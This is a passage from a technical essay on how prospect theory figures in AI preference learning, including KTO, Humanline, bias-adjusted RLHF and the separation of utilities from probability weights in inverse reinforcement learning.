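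The push on each reply is strongest when r equals the reference point, z₀. When r is 60 above or below z₀, the push is about 1% as strong, so replies that are very easy or very hard for the model to learn have almost no effect on KTO training. This helps if the hard replies are mislabelled and hurts if they are what the model most needs to learn.

### What KTO keeps and what it leaves out

The logistic curve preserves diminishing sensitivity on both sides of a reference point. Loss aversion is optional and off by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good replies between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. In one test, they gave bad replies twice the weight of good ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion estimate of 2.25. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They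 suspect that a higher weight on bad replies would suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately leave out probability weighting. They reason that people do not see the full distribution of a model's replies, so a function that distorts it is irrelevant. That is sensible for labels on finished texts, which involve no gamble, but it removes the part of prospect theory that conflicts with the independence axiom. For a fixed reference point, averaging values at their true probabilities is expected utility with an S-shaped utility function, so no setting of λ or β could produce the common-ratio reversal.

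Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a wider family, the human-aware losses. A loss belongs if, apart from multipliers and constants, it is the average of a non-decreasing function applied to the log-ratio minus a reference point. DPO qualifies, with the rejected reply supplying the reference point. So does the clipped loss of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The definition requires neither loss aversion nor an S-shaped curve, so membership is only weak evidence that a loss resembles human judgement. The name alludes to "hardware-aware" methods, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say they do not mean that a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour.

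### KTO's record

In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Its largest reported gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Even after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good replies from KTO's training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO outperformed one trained with DPO.

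The shape of the curve affected performance in these tests. Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points, and replacing the S-shape with a curve like DPO's, which keeps falling steeply for losses, lowered it by 11.0 points. But the labels came from AI feedback, and GSM8K answers are right or wrong, so the results provide little evidence about human perception.

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation that does not rely on psychology. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer reply A to reply B and 40% prefer B. With β = 0.1, the model that minimises the DPO loss multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A over B by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to give B, the trained model is still more likely to give B, even though most evaluators prefer A. A KTO update with equal weights always shifts the odds towards A. Real feedback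 often contains such contradictions.

KTO's early lead has not held up as a general rule. *Humanline* (2025), discussed below, compared KTO with DPO on the same model and data. After adjusting for length, a judge model preferred DPO's replies to those of GPT-4 Turbo 18.1% of the time and KTO's 17.4%, a difference well within the error. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its own method, EXPO, beat KTO on a dataset of conversations. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO five times each and found none significantly better than the original. It estimates that the choice of loss function changes accuracy by about one percentage point, while model size changes it by about 50.

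Researchers still use KTO where feedback comes as a separate label for each output. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts human-aware losses to continuous control.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, extended KTO to image generators. They tried concave, convex and S-shaped utility curves, and the S-shaped curve worked best. They doubted that prospect theory's other assumptions about people applied to image generation, and they represented subjective probabilities by fixing how often training sampled liked and disliked images.

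### Humanline puts the weighting back

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, challenge the decision to leave out probability weighting. They try to explain why online training, which uses fresh replies from the current model, usually beats offline training on a fixed collection of replies. In their view, a model's usefulness to a person depends on what she thinks it is likely to produce. If she overweights extreme replies, as prospect theory suggests, the training data should overweight them too. Fresh replies come closer to the distribution she perceives than replies from some other model.

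A person who uses a model every day faces a kind of gamble, with mostly good replies and an occasional terrible one, and she may misjudge how often the terrible ones occur. But *Humanline* does not measure such misjudgements. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assume that the distortion has the same shape for model outputs as for money, because measuring it across all possible replies is intractable, and they list this assumption among the paper's limitations. They also treat the perceived probabilities as a distortion of the current model's probabilities, which users never see.

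The method starts from rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. For each token, let q be its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let M be an upper limit on q. Ordinary rejection sampling keeps a token with probability q/M. The Humanline rule draws a number B between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution with parameters γ and 1, and rejects the token if q < M × B. It therefore keeps the token with probability (q/M)^γ, where γ is the exponent of the weighting function.

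With M = 4 and Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61, a token with q = 1 survives 43% of the time instead of 25%, and one with q = 0.25 survives 18% of the time instead of 6%. The rule thus rejects fewer of the tokens that the new model has made less likely. In training, rejected tokens stay in the text, but the model does not learn from them.

The link between this rule and human perception is weak in three places:

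- The derivation assumes that a reply with probability p gets the weight p^γ. A 200-token reply whose tokens have an average probability of 0.74 has a total probability of about one in 10^26, and the formula inflates it some 15 billion times. One in 10^26 is far outside the range for which Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonable fit.
- The formula weights each reply separately, which is the approach that cumulative prospect theory replaced. The two agree only if all the better replies together are much less likely than the reply in question.
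- If the new and reference models are identical, q is always 1. The rule then keeps every token equally often, and the sample follows the model's true distribution. Someone who distorts probabilities would distort these too.

### Clipping as a special case

PPO and its successor GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) limit how far one round of training can move the model. GRPO generates several replies to a prompt and rewards each by how far it scores above the group's average. Both methods clip q to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so moving q beyond that range does not increase the clipped part of the objective.

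Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a more general version of their sampling rule, which lets B follow any beta distribution and applies a second test to 1/q. As the spread of B shrinks to zero, the random thresholds become fixed, and the rule keeps only tokens with q inside a fixed range. They therefore describe PPO and GRPO as "perceptual losses" that already imitate a human bias.

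Clipping and probability weighting belong to the same flexible family, but the proof does not imply that clipping works because people distort probabilities. Under prospect theory, the first parameter of the beta distribution is at most 1 and the second is exactly 1, but both must grow without limit to produce clipping. In that limit, the exponent that Tversky and Kahneman measured no longer appears, and the bounds of the clipping range can take almost any values.

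### What Humanline achieved

For practical use, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh use two simpler changes instead of random sampling. Every few steps, they replace the reference model with the learning model's previous version, which they call syncing. They also clip q to the range 0.22 to 4.48 before it enters the loss. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

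| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

Offline GRPO with these changes took less than a sixth as long as online GRPO. The gains depend partly on the length adjustment. Without it, Humanline raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, while online KTO reached 19.5%. The gains also depend on the data. A larger model matched online DPO when trained on one collection of replies, but fell about 10 points short when trained on another.

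A small model trained with the Humanline changes solved 59.3% of the problems in a mathematics test, the same share as with standard GRPO, even though it generated new training answers 64 times less often. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined online training with a Humanline-like method.

Most of the improvement came from syncing. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh justify syncing on the grounds that people's standards shift as the model changes, which is an idea about reference points. Clipping, which they connect to probability weighting, closed the rest of the gap. The full sampling rule did no better than clipping.

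### Is the analogy more than formal?

Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that people distort probability systematically and in a consistent shape, so one can replace amounts of money with amounts of information. There is a mathematical reason to treat the log-ratio as an outcome. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that if a model has been trained to the optimum on a person's true rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, each reply's log-ratio multiplied by the strength of the penalty equals the reply's reward minus a constant for that prompt. In that ideal case, the log-ratio tracks what the person values. During training, though, it measures only how far the model has moved from the reference model, and making a reply more likely does not make it better for its reader.

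"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports that human judges preferred KTO's replies to the dataset's own in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for DPO. This lead of 10.8 points was about twice KTO's lead when GPT-4 was the judge. The paper suggests that the lead was wider with human judges because Bradley–Terry preferences do not determine prospect-theoretic values. Adding ten points to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes no preference between them, but it can move them all from below a fixed reference point to above it. The argument is valid, but each human win rate has a margin of error of more than five points, so the wider lead may be due to chance.

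*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists prospect theory as KTO's "preference model", in the column where it lists Bradley–Terry for other methods. The label describes where KTO's loss came from, but KTO does not predict which of two gambles an evaluator would take. Its developers set λ and β by what works on benchmarks, much as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh set their clipping range, so good performance is weak evidence about evaluators. In the mathematics result, for example, the rewards came from checking format and correctness, with no evaluator involved. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh suggest that human biases may still matter there because the reasoning is written in human language. A simpler explanation seems to be that their changes make training on older data more stable.

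Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. Researchers could measure the difference by offering people gambles over replies, such as a choice between a model that is excellent 95% of the time and useless otherwise and one that is reliably decent. They could then check whether each person prefers a model trained with a loss that uses their own fitted weights to one trained with the default loss.

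## The case against building in a theory of biased choice

Opponents of building prospect theory into a learner argue that the theory's only support is its fit to experiments, and that this fit is too loose for a theory that would underlie everything else the system learns about people. They don't claim that people maximise expected utility.

### Two ways to do without the theory

Expected utility theory can describe people's choices badly and still be a good standard for them. The arguments for it concern what a person could coherently want. One is that someone who violates the independence axiom can lose money through her own choices. Nobody has a comparable argument for prospect theory, and Kahneman and Tversky, who proposed it, wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility they described must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences".

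The critics add that no system can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences. If a person would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, no ranking of the three respects all her wishes, so a utility function that fits most of her choices gives up little that any system could have delivered. They would therefore either represent people by utility functions or learn their choices, inconsistencies included, without a background theory, though they concede that there are options in between. The second approach would assume only that people can answer questions, perhaps differently each time. The critics doubt that anyone will find an improved prospect theory that captures all the ways human judgement goes wrong, and they don't want an AI system's safety to depend on one.

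The reply is that a learner with no theory of error cannot decide which choices to respect. Helping someone is straightforward when a change is better by some of her preferences and worse by none. If her preferences conflict in arbitrary ways, there may be no such change. Anything the system does would then go against some choice she has made, so it needs grounds for setting some choices aside.

How consistently a person chooses something is a poor guide to how much it matters to her. Suppose a parent chooses time with her children over time alone on 70% of occasions, because on bad evenings she would rather be left alone, and chooses chocolate over no chocolate on 95%. She loves her children and merely likes chocolate, so the system should give more weight to the children. But a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 puts the first gap in value at 0.85 and the second at 2.94, which makes chocolate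 appear to matter more than three times as much. A lower β for choices about the children would correct this, but the learner can't infer from her choices alone that β should be lower, so it needs a theory of when her choices go wrong.

The critics are mostly choosing a standard for the system to act on, while their opponents want a way to interpret people's choices. Expected utility could work as a standard for action even if it doesn't work as a way to interpret choices.

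An argument by the economist Matthew Rabin shows how badly expected utility can describe people's choices. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, which defends expected utility as a standard, applies the argument to a man called Neville. He turns down an even chance of winning $55 or losing $50 whenever he has less than about $20,000. If he maximises the expected utility of his wealth, and each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least one eleventh for every $105 he gains. Between $15,000 and $20,000 it falls this way 47 times, for a total drop of about 99%.

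If one dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to Neville when he has $15,000, then gaining $5,040 adds at most 1,143 units, and each dollar after that adds less than 0.012. Losing $1,500 takes away at least 2,937 units. He would therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,500 or winning $150,000, which hardly anyone like him would do.

Prospect theory can explain Neville's response to both bets because it measures gains and losses relative to his current wealth. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the small bet has a weighted gain of 14 and a weighted loss of 32, so he refuses it. The large bet has a weighted gain of about 15,100 and a weighted loss of 640, so he accepts it. Neville might also refuse the small bet because he suspects that a stranger who offers it knows something about the coin. In that case, neither theory should be used to infer his values from his refusal.

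A financial assistant that learned a utility function for wealth from Neville's small bets would turn down very good investments on his behalf. So the critics' first option, keeping utility, still needs a separate account of how people choose.

### How well prospect theory fits

The patterns behind prospect theory are robust. In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's original choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They changed only the currencies and amounts, and every participant answered every question. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions that the theory relies on, although some effects were weaker than in 1979. This is strong evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but weaker evidence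 for prospect theory in particular, because the results also fit any other theory that produces the same reversals.

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested the rank rule directly. For example, a lottery might offer a 40% chance of a prize X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. The experimenter raises the $24 prize slightly and asks how far the $18 prize must fall for the person to be indifferent between the new lottery and the original. Her answer measures the weight she gives the $24 prize relative to the $18 prize.

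The weight of the $24 prize depends on X. It is w⁺(0.7) − w⁺(0.4) = 0.164 if X is $30, because the prize then ranks second, and w⁺(0.3) = 0.318 if X is $20, because it then ranks first. The $18 prize ranks last either way, and its weight stays the same. The cut she will accept should therefore almost double, although no probability has changed.

Bernheim and Sprenger found no evidence that ranks had even a modest effect. The usual parameters predicted changes about ten times larger than they observed. A nearly straight weighting curve would also have produced this result, but they ruled that out by varying the probabilities, which did change the relative weights. Weighting each probability separately, as in the 1979 theory, didn't fit either, because participants did not make the dominated choices it predicts. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight probabilities separately but also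 dislike lotteries with many different outcomes.

Defenders of the rank rule reply that the stakes were low and the questions complicated, so participants may have fallen back on rules of thumb. They also point out that the method needs utility to be roughly linear. Their strongest objection is that the proposed alternative, separate weighting combined with a dislike of many outcomes, can still favour a lottery that always pays less. Separate weighting values the earlier lottery, with ten equally likely prizes from $90 to $99, at $176, more than a sure $100. A dislike of many outcomes could explain a choice of the sure $100, which has only one outcome. But the sure $100 can be replaced by a lottery that almost always pays $100 and, with a total probability of one in a billion, pays one of nine prizes from $101 to $109. Both lotteries then have ten outcomes, so that dislike favours neither,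 and the theory still predicts that people will choose the one that pays at most $99.

The dispute over the rank rule is unresolved, and it matters more for some learners than others. The rule makes no difference to gambles with a single prize, but it determines almost every weight for Tung and colleagues' robot, whose actions each have 50 simulated outcomes.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, raises a more basic doubt about whether these distortions have much to do with risk. For example, ten of 100 boxes might contain $25 and the rest nothing. A lottery pays the contents of one box drawn at random, while the riskless version pays the average of all the boxes, $2.50, for certain. People misjudged the riskless payments in the same pattern as the lotteries, often just as strongly, and those who showed more distortion in one task tended to show more in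 the other. Much of what looks like probability weighting may therefore come from difficulty with arithmetic.

Defenders of prospect theory answer that nobody ever presented the weights as rational, so tracing them to faulty calculation does not refute the theory. Others have questioned whether participants understood the riskless task. If Oprea is right, though, the weights probably depend on how hard a question is to work out, and parameters estimated from money gambles may not apply to judgements about robots. This strengthens the critics' point about fit, but also the reply to them, because a learner that copies people's arithmetical mistakes is not respecting their wishes.

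Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, came close to trying the critics' second option, learning from choices without a fixed theory. They collected online participants' choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and fitted neural networks with different restrictions. One network had to follow expected utility but could learn any utility function. Another had the form of prospect theory and could learn both the value function and the probability weights. The least restricted network could let the value of one gamble depend on the other in the pair.

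The network with the form of prospect theory predicted choices better than the one restricted to expected utility, and with enough data the less restricted networks did better still. Peterson and colleagues then found a simpler model that came close to the best network. It mixes two value functions and two weighting functions, and the mixture depends on the pair of gambles. The critics are therefore right that prospect theory leaves out something systematic. But expected utility did worse on the same choices, so their argument from poor fit is even stronger against using expected utility to interpret people's choices.

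A later analysis of the same data is a reason for caution about learning without a theory. In *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found that when one gamble stochastically dominated the other, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than those in an earlier laboratory study. They suspected that the online participants answered more carelessly. A network trained on the laboratory data, with structured random error added, predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them. A flexible network fits the carelessness in its sample along with everything else, without distinguishing between them.

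Preference learning is also a harder setting than these experiments. A developer who asks people to compare plans does not know every prize and probability, as Peterson and colleagues did, and has far fewer comparable questions to learn from.

### Discounting doubtful judgements

A recent proposal keeps the Bradley–Terry model and makes only the noise parameter depend on the judgement. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to read each question, the two answers and the evaluator's choice, and to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. They then set

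β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × [θ − D]))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β drops around it. In their larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A judgement with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, one with D = 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. In practice this is close to a filter that keeps judgements below the threshold and throws away the rest.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions that psychologists and other researchers had designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases. CogBias covers 29 biases and has about 29,000 questions after the removal of those about stereotypes. One example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people who read a description of a politically active woman judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues kept one correct answer and one answer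 that the bias would favour from each question.

Horter and colleagues simulated biased evaluators instead of recruiting people. For each question, they created three labels marking the biased answer as better and one marking the correct answer as better. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the language model chose the correct answer to CogBias questions not used in training. Before this training, it chose correctly 42.4% of the time.

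| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1. A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the method, and its truthfulness on unrelated questions did not fall significantly. On BRU, the model trained with the method scored 49.2%, while models trained with a fixed β scored about 10%. It scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but this difference was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

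The data made the collapse with a fixed β inevitable. When three of every four labels favour the biased answer, a reward model that fits the labels must favour it too, and multiplying every β by the same number does not change the majority. With a varying β, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its one label has more than three times the β of each biased label. The steep formula easily produces such ratios if the judge scores the labels correctly.

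The improvement therefore depends mostly on how well the judge recognises bias. The judge identified the biased answer in a pair 98% of the time on BRU and 82% on CogBias. For the 21 biases in CogBias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, the trained model beat the fixed-β model by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. In another test on BRU, accuracy fell from 54.6% to 9.4% when Horter and colleagues gave the formula only the question's likelihood of provoking a bias, and not whether the chosen answer showed one.

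When one answer is correct and the other is biased, a judge that can spot the biased answer has already identified the correct one. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues also used 20 questions with known answers per bias to find biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and then reversed its scores for those biases. They compared their method with fixed and random values of β. Comparing it with training on the judge's own choices, without the simulated human labels, would have been more informative because it would show whether the labels added anything.

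In another test, as random noise lowered the judge's accuracy from 83% to 57%, the formula still reduced β for biased labels by more, on average, than it wrongly reduced β for correct ones. But this test covered only the β values. A reward model trained on three biased labels for every correct one would still need a threefold difference in β on each question to learn the right answer.

Even with better judges, the method could not treat a label as evidence for the answer the evaluator rejected, because β is never negative. If every evaluator makes the same mistake on some type of question, lowering β weakens the evidence for the wrong answer but adds none for the right one. The simulations did not test this case, because their data always contained a correct label for the method to amplify.

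When choices involve risk, the judge may remove information that the learner needs. In the earlier example, a collision costs the evaluator 25 units, and she accepts a 1% chance of one only to save more than one unit. If the judge flags all her refusals as overcautious, the learner is left with only her acceptances. On the assumption of expected utility, every collision cost from zero to 100 units fits those equally well. A learner with the right weighting curve would use both her refusals and her acceptances, and would arrive at 25.

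The judge would also struggle to decide which refusals to flag. The conjunction fallacy is a mistake whatever a person values. But refusing to take a 1% risk of collision to save half a unit is a mistake if a collision is as bad as losing 25 units, and sensible if it is as bad as losing 100, and the learner is still trying to find out how bad a collision is. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and answer that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That list of established biases is itself a theory of error, built into the judge instead of the choice model. It seems to work well where there is a known right answer, which attitudes to risk mostly lack.

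### Preferences without a reward function

If developers want to learn inconsistent choices as they are, they may have to give up the reward function too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three replies to a prompt, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of two thirds. To match these probabilities, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 would need to give A a reward 0.69 higher than B, B a reward 0.69 higher than C, and C a reward 0.69 higher than A. No reward function can do this, because the differences around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08. The model fits best when it gives all three replies the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

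Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every evaluator is rational. Suppose one evaluator ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each evaluator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A learner that treated such a cycle as evidence of bias would be mistaken.

Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed reward model can make this problem worse. A model that uses few features of a reply cannot tell some replies apart, so it misses real preferences between them. More features let it distinguish more replies, but they also expose more preference cycles that no reward function can fit. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot replies, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

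Several research groups have dropped the reward function for this reason. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict the chance that people prefer one reply to another. They then look for a way of replying that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the example, this means giving A, B and C equally often, which wins half the comparisons on average against any one of them.

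This leaves the learner without a scale of value. A delivery robot with a reward function can work out how many minutes saved would justify a 1% risk of collision, even if no evaluator ever considered that trade. It cannot work this out if it knows only that people prefer a fast trip to a slow one, and a slow trip to a crash. Somebody has to ask people about the gamble, and their answers will again contain whatever distortion they bring to small probabilities. The learner also has more to learn, since 100 replies form 4,950 pairs but have only 99 independent differences in reward. Finally, a model of pairwise preference cannot tell a bias from a value. From Horter and colleagues' simulated labels, it would learn that the biased answer wins three times out of four, and the system trained on it would give that answer.

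## Whether values can be separated from distorted judgement in the data

To serve an evaluator rather than copy her, a learner needs separate estimates of how much she values each outcome and how much weight she gives each probability. Getting them is a statistical problem, which the developer can solve by designing the questions for that purpose and making a few assumptions about how she chooses. But even a learner that had both estimates and predicted every choice correctly would still have to determine whether the weighting is a mistake or part of what she wants. That is a normative question, and choice data alone cannot answer it.

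### Setting a chance against a sure thing

Suppose an evaluator finds a 50% chance of $100 exactly as good as $40 for certain. If the utility of nothing is zero, her answer means that

w(0.5) × u(100) = u(40)

If her utility is simply the amount of money, she gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.40. If her utility is the amount raised to the power 0.756, then $40 has half the utility of $100, and she does not distort the chance at all. If her utility is the square root of the amount, she gives the chance a weight of 0.63. Raising the stakes does not distinguish these explanations if she always asks for 40% of the prize, because all three then fit every answer she gives about 50% chances. The collision example had the same problem, since disutilities of 25 and 100 fitted the same answer.

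Varying the probability only partly separates her values from her distorted judgement. In that example, the time saving she requires equals the weight she gives to the chance of a collision times the disutility of the collision, so doubling the disutility and halving every weight would leave all her answers unchanged. The developer can rule this out by asking about a collision that is certain to happen, which must have a weight of 1, but few people could answer such a question seriously. Otherwise, the developer must assume a formula for the weighting curve.

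The choice of formula then matters, especially for rare events. Suppose she follows Tversky and Kahneman's formula and answers questions about 10% and 50% chances of a collision. A learner that uses Prelec's formula instead, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), still puts the disutility at about 25. If the questions are about 1% and 0.01% chances, however, the same learner can fit both answers exactly with a disutility of 44, so more answers at those two probabilities would not expose the error.

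### The trade-off method

In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a way to measure utility without knowing the weights. Its questions offer two gambles on the same event, instead of a gamble and a sure thing. With a coin toss, it works as follows:

1. Ask for the amount x₁ that makes "x₁ on heads, nothing on tails" exactly as good as "$100 on heads, $25 on tails".
2. Ask for the amount x₂ that makes "x₂ on heads, nothing on tails" exactly as good as "x₁ on heads, $25 on tails".

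Let π_H and π_T be the weights she gives to heads and tails. Rearranging her first answer gives

u(x₁) − u(100) = (π_T / π_H) × [u(25) − u(0)]

and rearranging her second gives

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = (π_T / π_H) × [u(25) − u(0)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step in utility from $100 to x₁ equals the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever the weights are. Further questions of the same kind extend the scale.

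An evaluator with square-root utility might give heads a weight of 0.421, Tversky and Kahneman's median figure for a 50% chance of the better prize. She would answer $285 and then $564. An evaluator with the same utility and no distortion would answer $225 and then $400. For both evaluators, the two steps are equal in utility.

The learner can then measure the weights. It sets the utilities of $100, $285 and $564 at 0, 1 and 2, and asks the evaluator what chance of $564, with $100 otherwise, would be as good as a sure $285. That chance must have a weight of one half, because the utility of $285 is halfway between the other two. An evaluator without distortion would answer 50%, but this one would answer about 65%.

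The weights cancel as long as heads and tails each keep the same weight in both questions. This is true under expected utility and both versions of prospect theory. It also holds if, as Bernheim and Sprenger suggest, people weight probabilities separately and dislike lotteries with many outcomes, since every option here has two. A developer can therefore measure utilities without settling the dispute over the rank rule. The evaluator doesn't need to know the probability either, so "if it rains tomorrow" could replace the coin. This is useful because people who judge plans seldom know the odds. The weight then combines her belief about the chance of rain with any distortion of that chance, and the method does not separate the two.

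### What the method asks of a developer

Ordinary preference data contain few comparisons of this kind, because the second question must include the answer to the first, and both must use the same event and the same amounts on tails. Liu and colleagues also choose questions based on earlier answers, but they give their learner the value of every outcome in advance.

The outcomes must also come in fine gradations, as money and minutes do. Collisions do not, but the developer can apply the same principle by asking what delay would be as bad as a collision if each had a 1% chance of happening. The evaluator gives the 1% chance the same weight on both sides, so the weight cancels. If delays count in proportion to their length, the evaluator in the collision example would name a delay of 25 units, which is her true figure.

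Noise is a more serious problem, because each answer is used in the next question. If the evaluator with square-root utility says $313 by mistake instead of $285, her next answer, given without error, will be $604. The learner will treat the two steps as equal in utility, although the first is 12% larger. Mistakes of this size are likely, given how weakly Tversky and Kahneman's students agreed with their own earlier valuations. The learner can offer many comparisons instead of asking for an amount, and look for the amount at which she picks each option half the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that amount does not depend on β, so noise means the learner needs more questions but does not bias the result. Systematic errors would still bias it. If the gambles are for real money, she also has a reason to overstate x₁, since it becomes a prize in the next question.

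An unknown reference point can stop the weights from cancelling. Suppose she expects $200. In the first question, both outcomes of "$100 on heads, $25 on tails" are then losses, and the median estimates give heads a weight of 0.546. In the other option, x₁ is a gain, and heads has a weight of 0.421. The learner would not detect this difference without information about what she expected. Keeping every amount well above anything she could have expected reduces the risk.

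### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually has to work with whatever behaviour was observed. Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate preferences from choices made over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and finds that they use closely related formulas and share a basic limitation: many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

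This is true even when the learner has the right choice rule. Suppose a reward function gives a robot five points for entering a corridor and takes them back when it leaves. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the robot always ends up outside, the points never change its total, so it behaves as if they did not exist. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows in general that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind. A learned reward can also absorb a traveller's beliefs and constraints when the data omit them, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns in a review of travel research. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed will seem to dislike bridges.

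In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) try to separate a person's task from her attitude to risk. In their model, each step earns a known reward, and the person maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U is an increasing function that the learner has to find. Her choice in a given situation can therefore depend on what she has already earned. For example, she might prefer a gamble between €150 and nothing to a certain €50 if she already has €1,000, but not if she has nothing. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 participants what they would do in a small five-step problem, the choices of 10 depended on past earnings, which standard models of inverse reinforcement learning do not allow for.

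Behaviour in one environment only loosely constrains U. If she takes the sure €50, her choice shows only that U(50) is at least as large as the chance of winning times U(150), and many functions satisfy that. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly and yet, once the probabilities or the rewards change, share no optimal policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation). They also prove that a learner could identify U uniquely from every optimal policy in every possible environment. No real dataset comes close to that, but the theorem shows that observing behaviour in varied environments can help.

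Their model is a form of expected utility, so it cannot represent probability weighting. For someone who weights probabilities, more varied data would eventually show that no U fits. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and uses the median weights. To her, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $42, and a 50% chance of $42 is worth $18. An expected-utility learner would infer that $18 has a quarter of the utility of $100. But a 25% chance of $100 is worth $29 to her, so $29 must also have a quarter of the utility of $100. If more money is better, $18 and $29 cannot have the same utility. A learner that saw only one of these choices would find a function that fits, and the data would not show that it was wrong.

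Lazzati and Metelli call estimating rewards and U together the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it for later work. A learner for prospect theory would have to estimate rewards, a value function, a reference point and two weighting curves.

### How wrong the model can be

No developer will have an exact model of how people choose, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming rationality does harm, of the kind shown in a simple example. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and writes it on the last one. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never, so a learner that assumes rationality becomes more confident each day that she does not care about it. When she finally writes it, the learner has to treat much of its data as noise. A learner that allowed for procrastination would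 not have ruled out that she cared all along.

Accurate predictions are weak evidence that a learner has inferred someone's values correctly. If somebody does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a learner that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. Comparisons that involve serious danger may be just as rare in preference data, so a learner could be badly wrong about them and still have high overall accuracy.

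*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. If the learner assumes that people always choose optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, the learned reward function will have the same optimal policies as the true one, provided that the person's most likely action in every situation is one that is best for her and every other action has a nonzero probability. For the learned reward function to rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β.

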